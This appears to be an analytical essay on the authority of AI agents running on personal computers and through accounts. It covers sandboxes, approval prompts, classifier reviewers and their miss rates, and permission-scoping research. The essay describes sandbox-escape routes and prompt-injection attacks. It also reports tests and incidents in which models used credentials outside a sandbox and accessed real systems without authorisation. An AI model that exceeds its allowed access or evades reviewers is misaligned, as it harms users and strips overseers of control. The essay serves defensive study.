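The table compares five agents running on a personal computer, as their makers described them during 2026. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are coding agents from Anthropic and Google, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people instruct through chat apps.

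| Agent | What its shell commands can reach | What triggers a question | Operating system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November) | Everything the user can | Few actions, because a classifier reviews most risky ones instead | Off by default |
| Codex (August) | Most files for reading, the project and temporary folders for writing, no network | A request to go beyond those limits | On by default |
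| Cursor in Auto-review mode (August) | Much the same as Codex | Some actions that cannot run in the sandbox | On for commands that can work in it |
| Gemini CLI (June) | Everything the user can | Each file edit or shell command | Off by default |
| OpenClaw (early 2026) | Everything the user can | Depends on the user's settings | Off by default |

Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user says they trust the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Until recently, its sandbox on Linux and Windows allowed access to any path it could not evaluate, such as one on certain network drives. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.150 blocks these paths instead.

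Cursor runs pre-approved actions immediately and runs other shell commands in its sandbox if they can work there. Everything else goes to a classifier, which can allow the action, redirect the agent to a different approach or prompt the user, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

Claude Code's optional sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under separate permission rules. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though users can change this setting.

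These sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. Cursor's *Run modes* says the sandbox blocks the network by default but lets the agent read files outside the project without approval. An agent could read a private key in another folder, and only the network limit would prevent a command from sending it to a stranger. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, since a program that can write anywhere could alter the system to get network access.

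An agent could also escape its sandbox by changing a file that another program will run later, as Flatpak applications could by editing `.bashrc`. Codex makes a project's `.git` folder read-only because it can contain scripts that run when the programmer saves a version of the code, and Cursor protects those scripts too. But a user can make this kind of escape possible again by exempting a command from the sandbox. If someone exempts `docker compose` in Claude Code, the agent can edit the file that controls what `docker compose` does and then run the command with the user's full authority.

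### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a job. They may have rejected many of these plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they had evidently read them.

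Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which can itself run any shell command.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the checks. Anthropic advises people to use this mode only in a container or virtual machine, but the figure does not show how many sessions ran in one. Some were probably safer than the figure suggests, since prompts are sometimes turned off because the agent is already isolated, as Docker does in its ready-made sandbox for Gemini CLI.

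Even with the checks bypassed, Claude Code normally asks for confirmation before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's whole home folder. Anthropic later added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that lets users turn off this prompt too.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A "sizable minority" let any command beginning with `python` run outside Codex's sandbox. One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approval prompts, much as a restricted Deno script can start an unrestricted one.

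Both companies published these findings while promoting an alternative to prompts, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the behaviour is much like that of Office users who clicked "Enable Content", and the settings files record choices people made outside a study.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also directly compared people with its classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

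The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the other 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier's 937.

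Anthropic was measuring its own product and used the result to justify a new default. The testers were not risking their own work, and the test used obviously dangerous commands, which favor a classifier with a list of dangerous actions to block. These problems could have widened the gap, but they probably do not explain all of it. The study is good evidence that the classifier does better than people clicking through a long series of prompts.

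It does not show that the classifier is better than someone who reads each command carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that for such a person the change is "arguably a regression".

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model labelled 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

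### How the classifier decides

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. It began in March 2026 as an option developers had to enable, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August. By late November, new interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

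When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code generally does the following:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a question. It ignores rules broad enough to allow any command, such as one covering all of Python.
2. It allows most actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Protected files, such as the shell's startup files, are an exception.
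3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action it would otherwise block. It removed the file and web page contents because an attacker would put a prompt injection there.

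Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier is shown the attempted upload but not the file, and uploading passwords to a site the user has not mentioned is reason enough to refuse.

The classifier also has to determine what the user has agreed to. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), the agent might delete them from the shared server as well as from the user's computer. The classifier should block the server deletion, because the request was vague and the loss may be permanent. The user can approve a dangerous action in the conversation, but only by saying exactly what the agent may do. For example, "You can force-push" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, because it does not name the branch.

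The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March had two stages. The first was a quick yes-or-no check, biased towards blocking. If this check flagged an action, the model assessed the action again, reasoning step by step. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

### What it misses

The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The quick check alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

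In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code) as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In a later test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

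The 17% miss rate from March was measured on 52 cases from an agent that was too eager to finish its job, while the 7% was measured on attacks that Apollo designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. The two figures therefore don't show that the classifier had more than halved its miss rate. Anthropic warns that neither the attacks nor the 7% represent ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, even with the checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop.

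The results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access, compared with 5.83% when a second model reviewed the actions. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The test also used fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones.

### Is reviewed full authority a limit?

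A reviewer arguably does limit an agent's authority, because that authority depends partly on how other parties behave. If an agent could act only through a reviewer, and the reviewer refused every request to delete a certain file, the agent could not delete it.

The classifier is not very reliable. It reduces how often dangerous commands run, but any command it approves by mistake runs with all the permissions of the user's account. If an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands and the classifier misses seven, any of those seven could erase the user's other projects unless a working sandbox limits writing to the current project.

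Reviewing a command before it runs also has the limits of inspecting any program in advance. The command to install a library looks the same whether the library is safe or not. Willison pointed out in March that auto mode allowed the agent to install the libraries a project listed, so it would not stop an attack through a library someone had tampered with, like one that had happened that morning. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections "in a deterministic way".

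In Codex, an optional second agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox stays in place, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

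So the sandbox was a firm limit for about 93% of the actions, and the rest depended on the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of artificial cases involving the main kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

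A sandbox cannot fully replace the reviewer either. If a programmer lets an agent connect to a company's database to fix a fault, the sandbox has to allow the connection, and it cannot check whether the programmer wanted the agent to delete the customer records. A reviewer can compare the deletion with the programmer's request. Claude Code users can turn on both protections, but anyone assessing the worst an agent could do should assume that in auto mode without a sandbox it has the user's full authority.

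OpenAI gives its own staff less choice than its customers. The settings in its *Running Codex safely* permit only the two sandboxed modes, so employees cannot switch to full access. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff. Anthropic says the classifier once stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to the company's drive failed.

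### Agents that act through accounts

Personal agents get much of their authority from online accounts. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and start some of these tasks without a new request.

A sandbox on the user's computer cannot limit what such an agent does with an email account, because the email service carries out requests from software the user has authorised. Any firm limit has to come from the service or from the software around the agent. Many services let users grant permission to read email without permission to send it, but permission to send usually covers every recipient.

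Connecting an agent to an inbox is enough to give it private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Lists of permitted websites, like those Chrome keeps for its agent, would not separate the three, because they are all on the same site.

OpenClaw can combine this kind of authority with a shell on its owner's computer. If it accepts messages from other people, a stranger's text can reach an agent that can run commands. OpenClaw can run group conversations in containers while leaving the owner's own conversation unconfined, but the owner has to turn this on.

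### Tool servers and skills

Agents have also become plugin hosts. Many can connect to tool servers, programs that offer the agent extra operations, such as searching a database or creating a calendar entry. Most use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Users can also install skills, folders of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with scripts. Since March 2026, Codex users have been able to install plugins that bundle skills, connections to other applications and tool server settings, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog*.

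A tool server on the user's computer is often an ordinary program with the user's full authority. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover it, so a malicious server could read files that the agent's own shell commands cannot. Anthropic advises users who want a single limit around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

Tool servers rely on developers to label destructive tools, just as ActiveX relied on them to mark controls "safe for scripting". OpenAI's Codex asks for approval whenever a tool has the destructive label. A developer could omit the label by mistake or on purpose, so the check is useful mainly for tools whose developers the user already trusts.

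Unlike a browser plugin, a skill can do harm without containing any program, because the agent may follow its written instructions using authority it already has. A malware scanner that looks for dangerous code could miss a plain-English instruction to include the user's passwords in the agent's next report.

Some of these additions arrive with a project rather than from a store. A downloaded project can contain settings that tell an agent which tool servers to start or which commands to run automatically. Several makers therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before their agents use its settings. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes such a dialog for Gemini CLI, but users have to turn the feature on first. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), Codex also does not use credentials in projects the user has not trusted.

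The question in a folder-trust dialog is much like the one in Office's old warning bar. Users see it when they have just opened a project and may know little about it, and one answer can cover many files. The dialog works best when users can get something done without saying yes. In Codex's read-only mode, for example, they can ask questions about a project's code before deciding whether to trust it.

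Makers can also prevent a project from changing certain settings, even if the user trusts the project. Claude Code ignores project settings that would start it with the checks bypassed, and it doesn't let a project turn off the sandbox's limits on files. Users can still do both in their own settings.

### Where agents follow shells and macros

Agents are most like shells when they run without a sandbox, because every command they start gets the user's rights by default. But Codex and Cursor confine ordinary commands by default, which no widely used login shell does. A coding agent usually works on one project, so its maker can start with that project's folder when deciding what to allow. Red Hat had no comparable starting point when it tried to confine everything its users might do.

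Users still have to choose some of the limits. OpenAI is testing named profiles that list the folders and websites an agent may use. OpenAI's *Permissions* presents them as a way to grant enough access for the current task. A programmer can write a profile for a familiar project, but must still select it and notice when a task needs different access. Software that worked out the permissions for each task could save some of that effort.

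The history of approval prompts is closer to that of macros, since makers looked for alternatives once users had got used to approving requests. In August 2026 OpenAI retired an optional Codex policy that required approval for every command that might change something, even inside the sandbox. Vaughan explains that users who want those prompts now have to write rules for particular commands.

Microsoft stopped asking users whether to run macros from the internet and began blocking them. Anthropic also replaced its permission prompts, but with a reviewer that lets most actions proceed. Most people who open a Word document can do without its macros, but a coding agent that could not run commands would lose much of its purpose, so its maker is less free to block commands by default.

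Unlike a shell or a macro, an agent can choose a harmful command that neither its user nor an attacker asked for, because the command seems a sensible way to finish the job. Vetting authors and blocking strangers' files do not prevent this. But the user has stated the job in words, so a reviewer can compare each action with the request. Office could not make that comparison when someone opened a document without saying why.

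## The argument from these precedents to AI agents

Shells, Office macros and most browser plugins ran with full user authority for many years. If AI agents are the same sort of program, their makers may repeat the pattern. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. What an agent needs depends on its instructions, so nobody can write a fixed list of its privileges.
2. Makers give such programs full user authority, because limits break legitimate uses at once, while the harm from having no limits comes later and often falls on other people.
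3. Asking users to approve actions does not correct this, because they approve almost everything.
4. Makers impose firm limits only after widespread abuse.

If all four are true, agents will keep full user authority until abuse is widespread. Codex and Cursor already confine most commands by default, so this isn't true of every agent, but it could still be true of most. The argument also generalises from only a few systems. Microsoft made several of them, so the pattern may partly reflect one company's habits and customers.

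### Computing permissions from the task

An agent's user normally begins by describing a task, and software might use that description to work out which permissions to grant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to base an agent's permissions on its current task rather than on an identity it keeps across tasks.

Halil Burak Noyan tested the idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. Each task had a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The riskiest permissions counted three times as much as the safest. An agent got a permission only if three layers agreed:

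- **Department list.** Each department had a fixed list of permissions that its agents could ever hold.
- **Classifier.** A small language model read the task and predicted which permissions it needed.
- **Prohibitions.** Rules blocked dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work required both.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. The department lists alone cut the weighted total by 27.9% compared with an agent that always held all 15 permissions. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. The prohibitions made no further difference, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination.

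The 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. In about a fifth of tasks, it removed at least one permission the task needed, so an agent would have had to stop or ask for help. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for real use should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of its grants should be correct. No setting met both conditions. At one setting, the general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The trained classifier's figures at that setting were 21% and 23%.

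Some errors came from the list of permissions, which had a single permission for reading a database, whether the data was public or confidential. Wrongly granting that permission accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

Nobody carried out the tasks, so the experiment could not show what happens when an agent needs something new partway through. The classifier also relies on the task description, and will grant too much authority if an attacker has tampered with that description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about such methods and adds that a task's wording may leave its scope unclear.

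The results still weaken the premise about agents' needs. Software can estimate what many tasks require, which nobody could do for a whole shell session. But the estimates are wrong often enough to interrupt about one task in five, and similar interruptions led makers of earlier programs to avoid limits.

### A program with no developer to write its policy

Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, because they think an agent has no developer to write its policy. By contrast, the developer of an Android app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can choose its permissions, and other people can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them.

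In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for software projects, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, so it should have no other access to GitLab. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires reading but not writing. By then the agent has read the page, which may contain a stranger's instructions. If software uses the whole conversation to work out the new permissions, those instructions could mislead it.

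Christodorescu and colleagues want policies to be written in languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's total privileges. Such languages would make mistakes easier to find, but someone or something would still have to turn the user's words into a policy.

An agent's maker can write a reasonable starting policy, as OpenAI did for Codex, and leave later changes to be settled during the task, so it is an exaggeration to say that agents have no developer.

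### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose handling those changes with what they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, but never beyond a limit its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses units from a budget that refills gradually, and the agent can see how many before it chooses what to do.

A 2004 report proposed pricing access by its risk for people in the US intelligence community. Later researchers worried that constant decisions about prices would burden people, but software can compare prices at every step without that burden.

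The price per minute depends on the permissions borrowed and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The main forbidden combination is text from strangers, private data, and a way to send information out or change things. If an agent's session already includes a fraction φ of these three elements, the system multiplies the weights by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two. The system always refuses to add the third element to a session that has the other two.

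Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent can already read public issues, so its session includes text from strangers. Reading the code therefore uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. If the agent asks to read first and to write later, an increase for repeated requests raises this to about 14.

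| What the agent borrows | Minutes | Units per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, to find the fault | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Reading and writing, to fix it | 6 | About 14 | 84 |
| **Total if it borrows in stages** | **12** | | **93** |
| **Both from the start** | **20** | **12** | **240** |

Borrowing in stages is cheaper, and the agent can write for only six minutes instead of 20.

Parkinson and colleagues also imagine an agent that follows a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it. The owner then receives one request covering 22 more, which should look odd during a job that only involves summarising issues. The system blocks the agent from publishing anything, since that would complete the forbidden combination. This fixed rule prevents the leak in this example, while the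 budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. Nobody has yet shown that agents would choose cheaper permissions if they saw the prices. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which six of 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so agents do not seem to choose less powerful tools on their own.

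The fixed rules and the budget do not rely on the agent's judgement, but they work only if every permission the agent can use comes through the system that decides how much of the budget each one uses. If the agent found a password in a forgotten settings file, it could use it without drawing on the budget. The rules would also block some honest work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

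### What limits cost an agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that developers are tempted to give agents many tools and credentials from the start, because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what makers would lose by imposing limits. They tested 12 models, each with software that let it act as a coding agent, on 89 command-line tasks. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies:

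- **Open.** The agent was the super-user, with access to the whole network and permission to write anywhere.
- **Ordinary account.** The agent lost its super-user rights but kept open access to the network and files.
- **Strict.** The agent could also reach only an approved list of internet domains and write only to a few folders, and it had no way to regain super-user rights.

Linux enforced the policies, and the researchers did not tell the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit when something it tried failed.

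Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate was 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower than under the open one, and its average cost per task was 16% to 167% higher. The agent using Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary sandbox would reduce agents' success. Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but removing super-user rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the additional limits reduced it by only 1.8 points. Coding agents on personal computers usually run under an ordinary account anyway, so the 1.8-point drop is a better guide to what their users would notice, apart from any tasks that became impossible.

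The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strict policy. The agents' success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with an insignificant drop of two points on the other 50. A maker could therefore find out which tasks a proposed policy would disrupt by trying known solutions under it.

Agents rarely gave up when a limit blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it. When a sandbox blocks a feature of an ordinary Mac app, that feature usually stays broken until a programmer changes the app. An agent can sometimes find another permitted method by itself, so limits should stop fewer of its tasks, although its user may pay more.

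The study used one benchmark and did not test whether the policies would stop an attack. Even the strict policy let agents read files anywhere. Still, the study supports the claim that limits immediately make agents less effective, which matters to companies whose customers compare success rates. The loss looks much smaller than the one that made developers abandon the Mac App Store.

Some makers can avoid part of the problem by running agents on disposable cloud machines. The maker starts with a nearly empty machine, copies in one project and deletes the machine afterwards. The agent can have complete control of the machine without access to the rest of the user's files. Like a web page in a browser, it starts without that access, so nobody has to remove it. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code also has a default list of permitted internet domains, which Davidovich and colleagues adapted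 for their strict policy. But a cloud machine lacks the private servers and specialised tools that some jobs need. If the user adds passwords to reach them, the agent gets those passwords too.

The claim that harm falls on others is also less true of agents than of macros. Melissa overloaded the mail servers of organisations that had no say in Word's settings. An agent that deletes a project harms a paying customer, who can switch to a competitor. Agent makers therefore have some reason to prevent accidents early, but less reason to prevent leaks of other people's data.

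### Prompts, rules and reviewers

The evidence on coding agents and Office macros strongly suggests that approval prompts are weak. One possible improvement is to let users write rules before they start a job. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted.

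In the initial randomised sample, people who first wrote four rules blocked 19 to 25 percentage points less overreach than two groups who wrote none. When prompted about overreaching actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. These approval rates are not directly comparable, because the rules had already settled some actions before anyone saw a prompt. The groups without rules refused more than half of the overreaching actions, so prompts can be useful in a short session.

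Commercial agents increasingly use software to review actions instead of prompting the user each time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, then examined five commercial agents. The papers and open-source systems often used precise policies that ordinary software enforced, but the commercial agents made little use of such policies. Their only alternative to constant prompts was usually another AI model's judgement, which users could not always control.

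A reviewer can catch many actions that a tired user would approve, so makers can improve on approval prompts without waiting for a disaster. But the reviewer leaves the agent's authority unchanged. By making accidents rarer, it might also reduce the pressure on makers to add a sandbox, which would help the argument's prediction come true.

### Does abuse have to come first?

Office began blocking macros from the internet by default 23 years after the Melissa virus. But other systems had limits from the start. The first version of Java restricted applets, Apple's App Store opened with sandboxed apps, and Chrome's first release confined the part that handled web pages. Long delays were most common in systems where people already depended on the authority that their makers later wanted to remove.

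Some AI agents start in a sandbox and others that do similar work do not, so the work does not force makers to give agents full authority. Coding agents have been in wide use for only a few years, so the sandboxes in Codex and Cursor came sooner after wide adoption than Office's macro block did.

The makers of AI agents had warnings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real-world attacks on agents, including Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. None was an outbreak like Melissa, which suggests that published attacks can be enough to persuade some makers. They also had the history of macros and plugins to learn from, whereas Microsoft had much less to learn from when it designed Word's macros.

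The early sandboxes do not guarantee that limits will last. Users can turn limits off, and a maker under commercial pressure could change the default. Microsoft withdrew its macro block for a few weeks in 2022 after complaints, even though it had decades of evidence that the block was needed.

### Found instructions as loaded code

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that follows instructions it finds while working to a program that loads new code while running. Plugin hosts load code this way, and so do browsers when a page fetches another script. For agents, the new instructions may come from a skill, a tool's description or a note in a project. They change what the agent does, and often the user wants them to.

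Software makers usually respond to dynamic code loading by limiting what the new code can reach. Browsers combine several such limits, including Content Security Policy and the same-origin policy. They also support Subresource Integrity, which checks that a script from another company has not changed since the website's developer approved it. Android, by contrast, discourages apps from loading new code at all.

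Agents are harder to protect in this way. A website's owner chooses which scripts to include, while an agent's user may give a vague request and expect the agent to find the remaining instructions. Agents also often cannot tell who wrote a piece of text.

Codex's operating system sandbox does not depend on the model, so Christodorescu and colleagues go too far, at least for Codex, when they also describe sandboxing for agents as unavailable or unreliable. But the sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so an agent that accepts a planted instruction can use everything in the sandbox to carry it out, much as an old browser plugin could use everything the browser's user could. CaMeL separates found instructions from the agent's authority more thoroughly, but it loses the flexibility that makes those instructions useful.

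The comparison therefore supports part of the argument. Developers can use existing tools to limit the total damage an agent can do, but nobody has an equally good way to make the agent give less authority to instructions it finds in what it reads than to the user's instructions.

### Agents that take authority nobody gave them

An agent can refuse a bad instruction, which shells, macro engines and other earlier programs of this kind could not do. If someone plants a command to steal passwords, a well-trained model may recognise it, ignore it and continue its task. In that case, an agent with full user authority is safer than a shell that runs the same text, but this protection is unreliable.

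An agent that can choose its actions can also seek authority it was not given. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

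The difference between the two versions of Mythos suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. But it still occurred in 3.1% of scenarios, and an agent may carry out thousands of jobs. The percentages do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

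Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a real incident during a security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

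Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, so these cases are weaker evidence that it would knowingly exceed its authority.

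Anthropic later searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This suggests serious incidents are rare, although many of those records probably came from situations where one could not have happened. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

All these cases come from tests, and the real incidents came from security exercises that asked models to break into something, which is quite different from a programmer's ordinary request to fix a build. But *Permission Denied* shows that agents often look for another route when a limit blocks them on ordinary tasks too. Building a missing tool from source code is harmless, but using a password that someone left in another folder is not.

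Excess authority is more dangerous in an agent than in a shell, because a shell does nothing with spare privileges until someone gives it a command. Voluntary limits, such as PowerShell's execution policy, are also a poor model for agents, because an agent may be able to find a way around them.

Makers of agents also have a reason to act early, because they can observe some of the bad behaviour in their own tests before any outsider has exploited it. Microsoft, by contrast, could only guess how attackers would use macros or wait to find out.

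### Accounts beyond the sandbox

The precedents mostly involved one computer, where the maker of an operating system or browser could impose a limit without anyone else's cooperation. Agents also act through remote accounts, which a local sandbox does not cover. Running the agent on a disposable cloud machine does not help either, since deleting the machine does not restore a customer record that the agent deleted through a remote account.

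Some services already offer narrow permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue applications tokens that expire after an hour and grant only named permissions on named repositories. An agent with such a token could not read its user's other projects, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction to do so.

Agents that use websites through a browser are harder to limit. A policy about clicks and keystrokes is almost meaningless, because the same click might open a message or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which show more clearly what the agent is trying to do. It relies on information from each website's developers, and researchers still need a dependable way to turn a user's task into rules for those requests.

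An agent's maker can turn on a local sandbox without anyone else's agreement. To limit the agent's authority in remote accounts, the maker depends on thousands of separate services, many of which designed their permissions for people. Agents may therefore keep broad authority over remote accounts for longer than over users' own computers.
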